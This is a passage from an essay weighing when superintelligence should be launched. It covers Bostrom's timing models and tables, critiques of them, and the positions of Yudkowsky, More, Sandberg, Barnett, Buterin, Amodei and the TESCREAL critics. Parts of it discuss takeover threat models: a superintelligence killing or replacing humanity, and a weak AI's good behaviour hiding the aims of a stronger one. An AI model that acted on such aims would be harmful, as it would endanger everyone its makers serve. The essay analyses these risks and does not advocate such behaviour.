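*P*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*) = 0.0243/0.1304 ≈ 18.6%,

and the risk reaches that level after ln(0.5/0.186)/0.105 ≈ 9.4 years. The table of delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also has 9.4 years for this case. The rough calculation came out a little shorter because it used whole years and ignored the value of the time people live while they wait.

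The same formula shows what happens on other dates.

| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Share who die before launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 700 |
| 5 | 30% | 12% | 875 |
| 9.4 | 19% | 21% | 910 |
| 20 | 6% | 39% | 813 |
| 30 | 2% | 53% | 668 |

The best date is only slightly better than the dates around it. By waiting twenty years instead of nine, people would give up about a tenth of their expected years of life and cut the risk of extinction by two thirds. Someone who cared even moderately about future generations would probably accept that.

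The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait, because it assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The death rate among people alive today starts at that level and rises as they age. With a death rate of 1 per cent, the formula gives a wait of 17 years instead of nine.

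Bostrom worked out the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. The table gives some of them.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

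(For a starting risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the paper has 14.3 years, the same as for 80 per cent. That must be a slip, because its own formula gives 31.)

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls slowly. A short wait is enough if the risk falls fast, and if it barely falls, people die during the wait for very little gain in safety. If there is no progress in reducing the risk, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately even at a risk of 95 per cent, but never to launch at 99 per cent.

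### Impatience, better lives and caution

Most of the argument depends on the 1,400 years, and many people care less about the nine-hundredth year of their lives than about next year. Bostrom therefore tries a discount rate of 3 per cent, so that each year counts about 3 per cent less than the one before. This makes a bigger difference than his summary suggests. The 1,400 years shrink to 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or about 33, and the 40 years shrink to 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18. With discounting, a successful launch offers less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much. The highest AI risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent.

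In the worked example, discounting lengthens the best wait only from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the risk falls fairly fast. But if the risk started at 50 per cent and fell by 1 per cent a year, discounting would lengthen the best wait from zero to 29 years.

Bostrom next supposes that life after the launch is twice as good as life now, which shortens the wait in the example to 6.7 years. A better future can shorten the wait only so far, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. At these rates, they should keep waiting while the risk is above about 34 per cent, however good the future is. If the future is good enough, discounting also starts to favour launching sooner, since an impatient person doesn't want to put off a much better life.

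People also dislike gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year worth slightly less than the last, using a curve from health economics. This moves the best launch date in the model back up to 8.4 years away, but launching then still carries about a 21 per cent risk of killing everyone. The curve comes from research on lives of ordinary length, so applying it to lives lasting centuries is a guess.

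### Who should want to hurry?

People's remaining years vary widely around the average of 40. With the same starting risk and progress as before, the formula in Appendix A implies that someone with ten years left should want to launch in about four months, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait almost thirteen years.

Bostrom expects the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. He then adds prioritarianism, the moral view that a benefit counts for more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Poor people have fewer years left on average than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations, so giving their interests extra weight makes the best launch date earlier.

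One objection is that the old have already had their share of life, so the young should come first. In reply, Bostrom asks us to imagine a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at thirty, and a single dose of a treatment that would keep one of them alive until fifty. He thinks it implausible that the ten-year-old has a stronger claim just because he has lived less so far. Bostrom also considers the "full cup" view, that years beyond about seventy add little to a life. If so, the best date would be much later, since old people would gain little from a cure and young people would still risk their lives. He suspects that people find this view attractive because old age now means illness and loneliness, which a cure would remove. In one study of hospital patients over eighty, more than two thirds were willing to give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent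 health.

The study does suggest that old people value their lives more than others assume. But the argument from poverty works only if poor people would get the treatments. Bostrom assumes everyone would, and several readers doubted that the owners of a superintelligence would be so generous.

### Build it fast, then pause

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, because researchers cannot examine a superintelligence before it is built. He therefore separates the years before it is ready from a deliberate pause between building it and launching it. In his scenarios the risk falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year before the superintelligence exists. Once the pause begins, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent for five more years, and 2 per cent after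 that.

On these assumptions a short pause is usually best. A pause of 1.3 years appears repeatedly in his tables because he assumes that fast progress ends at that point.

The results become more extreme if people can also speed up the building. Suppose that the machine is ten years away, that launching it today would carry a 50 per cent risk, and that the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until the machine is ready. If the work can't be sped up, the best plan in the model is to wait the ten years, pause for another 1.3 and launch at a risk of about 16 per cent. If the machine could be finished at once, the best plan is to finish it and launch after the same pause, at a risk of about 26 per cent. People alive today would get the cure ten years sooner in return for ten more percentage points of extinction risk. By the estimate in *Astronomical Waste*, avoiding those ten points would be worth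 a delay of at least a hundred million years.

Bostrom bases his advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", on this calculation. He means that developers should move quickly until they can build a superintelligence, then be ready to pause before they put it to full use.

The pause is more useful if people can use it to learn how dangerous the system is. In another version nobody knows the starting risk, and researchers test the system each time they have reduced the risk by a fifth. Very dangerous systems usually fail, while fairly safe ones usually pass. In one scenario the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and reduce the average risk at launch from 15 per cent to 11.5. Bostrom notes that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

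Progress against ageing would change the paper's advice more than anything else in it. If people stopped dying of old age before the launch, they would lose much less by waiting. In one scenario, cutting the death rate to the level expected after a launch lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 with a lower discount rate. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90 per cent within five years. It might then make sense to delay superintelligence by fifty years, because most people alive today could expect to see it anyway. Michael Anissimov had told immortalists to fund work on AI risk first, and under this model people who fear AI also have a reason to fund research on ageing.

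Cryonics should also reduce the harm of waiting, as it did for Drexler. Oddly, the paper leaves it out, even though Bostrom himself plans to be frozen. He later wrote that current methods may already preserve people well enough, but that hardly anyone uses them.

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Developers might carry on in secret or move to military projects. Computers might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. A temporary ban might become permanent, or governments might build a tyranny to enforce it. He finds it more attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take precautions, since that kind of pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he admits that the leaders are only a few months ahead, while the best pause in his model is often longer than a year. A pause of that length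 would need an agreement between competitors, which would carry some of the dangers on his list.

### Future people, and what living people want

The most obvious objection to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it leaves out future people. Bostrom concedes this, and the subtitle limits the paper to "existing people". He had planned a second analysis from the impersonal view but put it off and warned that he might never write it.

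Critics thought the omission settled the matter in advance, because if only present lives count, and only superintelligence can make them much longer, people should obviously take a large gamble. Earlier generations could have reasoned the same way. Suppose an alchemist in 1600 had found an elixir with a 5 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone. By the first model, people should have drunk it, because 5 per cent of 1,400 years is 70 years, more than they had left, although almost certainly nobody would be alive today if they had.

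Bostrom replied that he does not regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a sounder view. He said that philosophers normally work out the consequences of such a part separately. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now, so the person-affecting view is closer than the impersonal one to how societies make decisions.

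He is probably right about government spending, but caring less about future people is different from not caring at all. One critic imagined everyone becoming infertile but otherwise living happily until they died. Almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, even though it would not shorten the life of anyone alive.

This leads to a second objection, which holds even if future people don't count for their own sake. Living people want more than extra years for themselves. They want their children to grow up, and many want humanity to continue after them. Bostrom thinks family concerns roughly cancel out, because old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. But this covers only love for particular people who are already alive. He agreed that people also want humanity to survive, but left that wish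 for the analysis he may never write.

Another critic objected to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a 19 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 19 per cent of people. Yet most people would call killing 19 per cent of people mass murder, and risking everyone's death is arguably worse, because it might leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom answered that killing a random group of people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had an equal chance. Both answers are reasonable, but they rely on values other than life expectancy. If those values count, it is hard to see why the survival of humanity should not count too.

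### Is the safety gain real?

The answer depends heavily on how fast the risk falls, which nobody has measured, and there is no agreed way to measure the risk itself. Bostrom therefore tries rates from zero to 99 per cent a year. His answers range from launching immediately to waiting 58 years and, at one extreme, never launching. He tells readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that even his most elaborate model leaves out much that matters.

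The tables establish only that a person who wants a long delay for the sake of people alive today has to believe that the risk is high and that the extra time would reduce it. Someone who expects safety research to make no progress can't defend a twenty-year delay this way, though they could still defend never launching if they thought disaster was close enough to certain.

The models also treat death as the worst possible result. Several readers feared that a superintelligence, or the people who controlled it, might keep others alive in misery. Suppose that a failed launch meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful one are good. Launching would then beat never launching only if

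1,400(1 − *x*) − 1,400*x* > 40, so *x* < 49%.

This is an extreme case, and nobody knows how likely it is. But a cure for ageing would make it possible to suffer for centuries, so anyone who counts the 1,400 good years should also consider that possibility.

### Olle Häggström's critique

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says Bostrom is among the biggest influences on his views on AI, and that Bostrom's paper shocked him. He makes some of the objections above, but he is angrier about how Bostrom presents his conclusions. He calls it a motte-and-bailey, which means arguing for a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack. In his account, Bostrom argues that people should hurry towards superintelligence, but can retreat to saying that this would follow if only existing people mattered.

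This has some merit. Bostrom states without conditions that surgery is the right comparison and closes with a slogan about moving fast, though he also writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. When another reader predicted that people would quote the paper carelessly, he agreed that they might and said the same happens to much of his work.

Häggström is less convincing when he treats the paper as a break with Bostrom's past. *Astronomical Waste* had already conceded in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people has a reason to favour speed. But Bostrom now devotes a long paper to that concession and has postponed the other side of the argument. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for this order of priorities, since a disaster could come before he gets to the other side.

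Häggström also doubts that ordinary people have the preferences the models assume. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000, and would think the question mad. This is a guess, as he cites no survey. But he is 58, which by Bostrom's reasoning gives him more cause to hurry than the average person, and he still firmly opposes hurrying.

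Above all, Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He doesn't insist that every person on Earth agree, which would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to support a launch before anyone attempts it. Bostrom had answered a similar complaint by pointing out that a surgeon's patient makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can help the patient make it. Bostrom also expects that whoever decides about AI won't use the fairest possible process, so he would rather ask how people can nudge the outcome.

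That may be realistic, but it weakens the comparison with surgery, because a few developers or governments would be deciding for eight billion people. Those people would not agree on a date even if they cared only about their own survival. The man with ten years left and the woman with sixty want launches more than twelve years apart, and a calculation based on the average person can't settle which of them should give way.

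## Why do opponents of death now disagree about the speed of AI?

On 9 January 2026, four people who had argued on the Extropians list in the 1990s met online to debate AI. Max More had since run Alcor, the cryonics provider, for ten years. His wife Natasha Vita-More, a designer and futurist, organised the event. Anders Sandberg had arranged to have his head frozen, and Yudkowsky had been writing against death for most of his life. The event announcement, *AI and Human Change*, called them "four longtime friends with different views". All four want people to live much longer, and More wants AI soon for that reason. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

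### Four old friends

Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports the debate from the optimists' side, as its writer admits. Max More argued that without AI, ageing will bring about the extinction of everyone now living. This stretches the word "extinction", since later generations would survive, but his point was that everyone now living would still be dead. He thought AI posed some danger. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the recording, he found Yudkowsky's scenarios compelling as stories but not as proof. He asked why many AIs, trained differently and under different pressures, should all turn against people. He also feared, as Peter Thiel does, that only a global authoritarian regime could stop everyone from building AI.

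Yudkowsky replied that a machine with a thousand aims, none of them friendly to people, would be as dangerous as a machine with one, and that it could use people's atoms for something else without hating them. He objects to any superintelligence built as a "black box", whose makers can't see how it works, and he considers today's language models black boxes. When Vita-More asked about countries that cheat, he imagined the United States and China agreeing that nobody would build superintelligence, then bombing North Korea's data centres if it tried to build one. He would call that a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

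Sandberg took the danger seriously but thought that several imperfect safeguards, layered like slices of Swiss cheese so that the holes seldom line up, might make AI safe enough. He granted that these safeguards would eventually fail. He said that nuclear weapons need control from above, while antivirus firms and friendly hackers keep computer viruses in check without it, and he placed AI somewhere between the two. He also thought a treaty on AI would be harder to police than one on nuclear weapons, because a bomb-maker needs a huge enrichment plant, while AI keeps getting smaller and more efficient.

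Vita-More wanted people to merge with AI and to give some weight to the machines' own preferences. Her Human+ AI Project objects on its website that Yudkowsky's metaphors "collapse possibility into inevitability". This is a fair objection to the metaphors, since a story about a machine that makes paper clips can't establish a probability, but it doesn't answer his complaint that nobody can inspect the machines.

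By Stellar Moments' account, Yudkowsky told the others that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". Between him and More this is mostly right, and it explains why the deaths caused by waiting trouble More so much more. About 62 million people die each year. A year's delay costs those lives only if the launch would otherwise have gone well. If a launch would kill everyone with probability *P*, the expected cost of a year's delay is

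62 million × (1 − *P*),

or about 56 million lives if *P* is 10 per cent and 620,000 if it is 99 per cent. To somebody who thinks the risk is small, each year of delay is a disaster on the scale of a world war. On Yudkowsky's estimate it costs comparatively little, because the people who die while waiting would almost certainly never have received the cure. He had counted the daily deaths as bitterly as anyone in 2004, when he still hoped that his own institute would build the machine.

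More's emphasis on the harm of waiting is a little odd for a former head of Alcor, since cryonics is meant to let people wait. A reader of Bostrom's 2026 paper argued that its arithmetic supports cryonics better than AI, because a failed revival doesn't kill everyone else. Bostrom answered that the social obstacles to cryonics were formidable. More's argument is therefore strongest for the billions of people who will never sign up with Alcor.

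### What the Proactionary Principle asks

More had worked out his general position in 2004, with other technologies in mind. That February, Vita-More chaired the Extropy Institute's Vital Progress Summit, where the keynote speakers included Aubrey de Grey, Ray Kurzweil and Christine Peterson. They wanted an alternative to the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties had adopted in some form. A strong version, in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, holds that people should take precautions against a threatened harm even before scientists have fully established its cause, and that whoever proposes the new activity bears the burden of proof.

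More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, objected that this rule counts the harm a technology might do and ignores the harm of going without it. If earlier generations had followed it, he wrote, there would be no chlorinated water, no electricity and no X-rays. His replacement asks seven things of anyone who is thinking of restricting a technology:

1. Put the burden of proof on the people who want the restriction.
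2. Judge the risk by the available science instead of popular opinion, and allow for common biases.
3. Deal with proven threats to health and the environment before hypothetical ones.
4. Treat natural and technological risks alike, and count the technology's benefits in full.
5. Estimate what people lose if they give the technology up, including the risks of whatever they use instead.
6. Restrict it only if the harm is both likely and severe, allow for people's ability to adapt, and keep the restriction in proportion.
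7. In choosing between restrictions, put human and other intelligent life before other species, immediate and more certain threats before distant and doubtful ones, and lasting harm before passing harm.

Life-extensionists had an interest in the fifth rule. Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* welcomed the draft and warned that giving up technologies "leads to millions of avoidable deaths from disease and aging". More kept revising the draft, and in November 2005 he told the Extropians that it had become the centre of a book he was halfway through writing (More, 2005).

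Max More thought people should learn "by acting" and deal with side effects through remedy and compensation instead of prohibition. His rules suit pesticides and modified crops, which were among his examples. If a new crop fails, farmers can go back to the old one, and everybody has learned something. The rules work badly for a technology whose first serious failure might kill everyone, since nobody would be left to learn from it or be compensated.

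The principle leaves room for this case. The sixth rule permits restrictions when the harm is likely and severe, and the seventh gives weight to irreversible harm, of which extinction is the extreme example. But the third and seventh also give priority to proven and immediate threats, and no threat to health is better proven than ageing. The same seven rules could therefore be used to defend a long pause by somebody who puts the risk from AI at 20 per cent, or to forbid one by somebody who considers the risk speculative. A later version from Extropy Institute adds that decision-makers should set a trigger for revisiting each decision. More's side would probably accept a halt more readily if it came with such a trigger.

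David Wood, a British futurist who had written a book on abolishing ageing, replied to More's article on the "existential opportunity" of AI. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, thought the article implied that people must either try to stop advanced AI out of fear or hurry to collect its benefits, and he rejected that choice. Sandberg's position in the 2026 debate lies between the two.

### A halt, and then smarter people

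*Book Review*, a sympathetic summary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes its claim as conditional, though the book's title sounds unconditional. The claim is that everyone will die if somebody creates a superintelligence in roughly today's conditions, with methods close to today's. The reviewer would add "probably", which Yudkowsky and Soares would not, but otherwise agrees.

They propose that nations enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better AI algorithms. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The ban on research is probably the hardest part for a libertarian to accept, since it would make some kinds of mathematics illegal. But the limit on chips depends on it, because better algorithms would let people build dangerous systems with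 fewer chips.

Yudkowsky demanded an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, which quotes this demand, estimates a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date for the restrictions. An anti-deathist who supports such a halt has to accept that many people now alive may die before it ends.

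In the debate, Yudkowsky said he had "some hope" for making human beings more intelligent. He argued that many people start out friendly and that others can check whether they stay friendly as they become more intelligent, whereas nobody can tell from a young AI's pleasant remarks what it will want once it is vastly smarter than its makers. He imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploaded people carefully altering one of their group, observing the changes, and gradually producing minds that could solve the problem of an AI's goals. In 2000 he had ruled out uploading because he expected it to arrive thirty years too late, but a worldwide halt to AI development would provide that time.

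Longer lives could then come through a superintelligence that enhanced people had made safe, or through the enhanced people's own medical research. A reader of Bostrom's paper favoured the second route, arguing that greater human intelligence would help with both lifespan and the alignment problem. But it would be slow. If parents used genetic techniques to have cleverer children in 2030, the children would start work in about 2050, and at the present rate some 1.2 billion people would die in between. Yudkowsky and Soares's ban would still let researchers work on ageing by other means, so not all of those deaths would result from the ban.

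### Would a pause kill people?

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, openly favours accelerating AI and thinks a pause would kill a great many people. But in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) accepts some delays. He would wait a year to cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but he would not wait ten years to cut it by one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved would die in the meantime.

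The billion looks too high, since ten years of deaths at the present rate come to about 620 million, or somewhat more as the world's population ages. His conclusion survives the correction. If only the people alive today count, and there are about 8.3 billion of them, one percentage point of extinction risk is worth

0.01 × 8.3 billion = 83 million lives.

If AI would prevent all deaths, delaying it by one year would lose 62 million lives, while cutting the risk that AI kills everyone by ten percentage points would save an expected 830 million. A delay therefore breaks even if it cuts the risk by about three quarters of a percentage point per year, as long as the risk itself is fairly small. A ten-year delay that cut the risk by only one point would lose over seven times as many lives as it saved. This count is rough, but it shows that Barnett and a supporter of a pause could share the same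 values and disagree only about how much a year of delay would reduce the risk.

Barnett thinks slowing AI down would make it hardly any safer. He considers the probability of human extinction from AI very low, and he argues that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. He thinks AI is improving in the same way, as models follow instructions and safety guidelines more reliably than they used to. A reader called titotal agreed that people learn from use but wondered why that was a reason to accelerate, since people find it harder to adapt when change is fast. The comparison with planes has a bigger weakness. People can investigate a crash and redesign the plane, but if Yudkowsky is right that a weak AI's good behaviour is little evidence of how a strong one will behave, years of safe use could end in a failure that nobody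 survives to investigate.

Barnett's disagreement with Yudkowsky is also about values. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* gave extinction enormous weight because it would destroy the whole future. Barnett answers that this is true of an asteroid but not of AI, because the machines that killed us would presumably survive and might settle the galaxy. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", dreadful for the eight billion people it would kill but not the end of everything of value. So he thinks we should weigh those eight billion lives against the lives AI could save, without adding 10²³ future lives to the eight billion.

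The argument depends on what the machines would be like. If they felt nothing, their civilisation would be worth nothing to anybody. Barnett sees no reason why consciousness should require a biological brain. He adds that, on Bostrom's terms, a delay would be worth much only if it permanently changed the far future rather than postponing the machines' rule. Charlie Guthmann, another reader, replied that his values would not vanish when he died, and that he would still prefer those future lives not to be horrible. This is a good reply, because knowing that somebody will inherit the galaxy is little comfort to a person who cares what they do with it.

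In older comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett gave a 1 per cent probability that all intelligent life, including AIs, will die out this century. This is not his estimate of the probability of human extinction. In the same comments, he mentions relatives who could be spared death or serious illness if AI comes soon, and whom he will probably lose if it is delayed by many years.

People also disagree about whether a pause would *kill* anyone. On LessWrong, a commenter argued that a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure does not harm the sick. Another replied by comparing a government that blocks medical progress by force to a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient. A legal ban is more like the gunman than the scientist, since it stops people who are trying to help. But developers who launch a machine that might kill bystanders also impose a risk on people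 who never agreed to it, so anyone who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it has at least as much reason to object to the launch as to the ban. Barnett, a consequentialist, does not find the distinction between causing and allowing harm compelling for either side.

Barnett acknowledges that he stands to make a lot of money from acceleration. He says he had been sceptical about AI risk since at least 2023, before he intended to start an AI company, and that he could have kept quiet if profit were his motive. Critics should still be careful with his judgement that the risk is small, because his whole case depends on it and he has the most to gain from it.

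### Can people speed up only the safe part?

Vitalik Buterin, the largest known donor to both causes, has tried to avoid choosing between speed and delay. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he described ageing as a problem that technology should solve and called excessive caution harmful, but said superintelligence deserves unusual care. He has put the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 10 per cent.

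He proposed accelerating technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and called this "d/acc", for defensive accelerationism. Better ventilation and faster vaccines would protect people from engineered diseases, and more secure software would protect them from hackers. People could adopt these technologies without a world government, which matters to him because he distrusts concentrated power almost as much as superintelligence. In the 2026 debate, the optimists similarly spoke of a "technological immune system".

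Defences against viruses and hackers may not stop a superintelligence, which could find attacks that nobody had prepared for. Buterin evidently saw this, and in January 2025 he added a fallback that would let governments cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. His position during that halt would be quite close to Yudkowsky's, but he wants the halt to be short and wants people to have built up their defences by the time it ends.

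Buterin's approach works only if people can separate the useful technologies from the dangerous one. For medicine, Guy Raveh, a reader of Barnett's essay, suggested speeding up biological tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and slowing down language models. Barnett thinks that would fail. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also needed other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. A cure for ageing will need discoveries, factories, trials and delivery, and general-purpose AI workers could help with all of them. That general ability also makes them dangerous, so he thinks nobody can remove the danger without losing much of the benefit.

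Barnett is probably right that a general AI would do more for medicine than a narrow one, but narrow tools might still do enough. A treatment that slowed ageing by half would save many of the people in his calculation and let everyone else wait longer for general AI.

### A century of medicine in ten years

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the most concrete predictions about longer lives. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. He thought this might double the human lifespan to about 150. Life expectancy had almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, so he reasoned that another century's worth of progress could be expected to double it again.

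The past rise in life expectancy is weaker support for Amodei's forecast than it seems. Most of the gain came from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood, as Amodei concedes, and Marvin Minsky had pointed out that the maximum lifespan hardly moved. But Amodei's forecast is far more careful than Drexler's claim that a machine could do a million years of research in one year. Amodei expects a speed-up of about tenfold instead of a millionfold because he allows for slow experiments, scarce data and clinical trials.

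Amodei has a personal reason for wanting faster progress. His father died in 2006 of an illness that doctors learned to cure in most cases a few years later, and Amodei has said that it angers him when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down. He nevertheless puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, which is higher than Buterin's estimate, and he runs one of the companies racing to build AI.

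Amodei's estimate of the risk therefore can't explain why he is in more of a hurry than Buterin. He disagrees with Buterin and Yudkowsky mainly about whether AI development can be stopped. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, calls the idea of halting or substantially slowing AI untenable because other companies and authoritarian states would carry on. If that is true, a careful company that drops out makes the world less safe. The argument is convenient for anyone who runs such a company, and every competitor can make it too. Häggström, who was equally angry with Bostrom, calls Amodei's position abhorrent. Yudkowsky agrees that one company's withdrawal would achieve little, so he wants a treaty.

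### Both views in one person

One writer who had thought about the dangers of AI for 25 years, and had favoured developing it slowly, lost his mother to bacterial meningitis. Her family history suggested that she could have lived another five to twenty years. He expects that within two decades, partly because of AI, medicine will start extending lives faster than people age, so he believes she may have died shortly before medicine could have kept her alive.

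He wrote that caution had been easy to recommend before her death, and that he now knew "the terrible price of taking even one day more". But he still believes that superintelligence threatens all life, and he takes into account the trillions of people who might be born later. After his brother's death, Yudkowsky knew what he wanted to do faster, whereas this writer says only that he hopes somebody will find a way through.

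The table compares these positions. Few of the people in it say outright whose lives count, so the third column is based partly on which lives they emphasise.

| Person | Estimate of AI risk | Whose lives count | Preferred speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Almost certain extinction with current methods | Present and future people | Worldwide halt, with superintelligence much later |
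| Sandberg | Serious, no figure | Present and future people | Go ahead behind layers of safeguards |
| Vita-More | Denies that disaster is inevitable | People, with some weight for AIs | Go ahead and merge with AI |
| More | Above zero, no figure | Mainly people alive now | Fast |
| Barnett | Human extinction very unlikely | Mainly people alive now, but AIs too | Faster than at present |
| Buterin | About 10% | Present and future people | Fast for defences, slow for superintelligence |
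| Amodei | 10–25% for a catastrophe | Present and future people | Fast, with safeguards |
| Bostrom, in his 2026 paper | Tries values from 1% to 99% | People alive now | Often fast, then a short pause |
| The bereaved writer | A threat to all life, no figure | Present and future people | Torn |

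## Does this history count against the case for AI risk?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained large models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Gilman (2026) reports in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction this decade above 10 per cent. Many people were hearing about AI risk for the first time, and several writers wrote about where the idea came from. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, thinks the rationalists' history matters because people from that community now want the public to trust them about AI.

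Critics have used this history to make at least three charges: that the worry about AI belongs to a single ideology, that it is a secular religion, and that rich men's wish not to die determined what researchers worked on.

### Seven movements or one?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres treat seven movements as one ideology, which they call TESCREAL after the initials of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means Ben Goertzel's hope that people will merge with machines and outgrow biology. Longtermism is the view that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres compares the seven to towns that have sprawled into one another, and says that each movement grew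 out of the last and shares many of its people.

Gebru and Torres published their joint paper in 2024. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they ask why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and trace the ambition to Anglo-American eugenics. They accuse the movement to build AGI of keeping the eugenicists' prejudices and of using the language of safety to escape accountability. They end by urging researchers to give up on an all-knowing machine and work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

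The critics have real evidence for the lineage they describe. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of the British Eugenics Society. Nick Bostrom claimed on the Extropians list in the 1990s that black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised after Torres found the message, though Torres complains that he did not retract the claim about intelligence. Torres also knows the movement from the inside, having belonged to it from 2009 to 2019 by Torres's own account (*The Media Is Failing Us*, 2026).

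This is ugly, and it is a good reason to examine closely what transhumanists have said about other people, but it has no bearing on whether a machine far smarter than us would do what we wanted. For the shared history to count against the case for AI risk, critics would have to show that the worry depends on transhumanist ideology, so that someone who rejected the ideology would have no reason to worry.

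The TESCREAL label makes that difficult. Torres defines a TESCREAList as anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements, and 120 different combinations meet that test. Someone who gives a tenth of their salary to buy malaria nets (effective altruism) and thinks climate policy should take account of the year 2300 (longtermism) would qualify. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, does find the concept useful for explaining Silicon Valley to outsiders. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI as soon as possible, both assume that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that people should vote. But Brennan points out that effective altruists often accept the argument about dangerous AI without accepting transhumanism.

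A digest of the 2024 paper by Globaia makes a narrower claim. It notes that many people linked to these movements don't hold all the views, and that the paper is about what drives the race to build AGI. The paper could be entirely right about that without settling whether AGI would be dangerous.

Torres has since tried to connect the two by definition. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, argues as follows:

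1. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for any event that would prevent a cosmic utopia full of digital posthumans.
2. AI alignment means making sure that a superintelligence does not cause an existential catastrophe.
3. So alignment means getting the superintelligence to bring about that utopia.

The first step of this argument gives only half of Bostrom's definition. He also included outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life", which people can want to avoid even if they don't want digital posthumans, so AI safety would still have something to offer people who don't want the utopia. Torres could fairly answer that even this half doesn't mention human beings, so it might not cover a case in which the machines killed everyone and carried on by themselves. Matthew Barnett's "catastrophe of replacement" shows that people do reason this way. But this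 complaint is about how Bostrom and Barnett value the outcome, and someone who values human beings more than they do has even more reason to worry about it.

In November Torres went further and wrote that if a superintelligence is aligned with this worldview, "our biological species will almost certainly die out". *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) offers some evidence that people in AI would welcome this. Its examples include a San Francisco symposium called "Worthy Successor" and Peter Thiel's long hesitation when a *New York Times* columnist asked him whether the human race should endure. But Thiel then said yes, and added that he would rather keep his body than become a computer program.

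Torres is too quick to group people who want machines to replace us with people who want to be free to change themselves. If everyone chose to become a posthuman, our species would end without anybody killing anyone. (Torres doubts that an uploaded copy would be the same person, in which case uploading would be a kind of suicide.)

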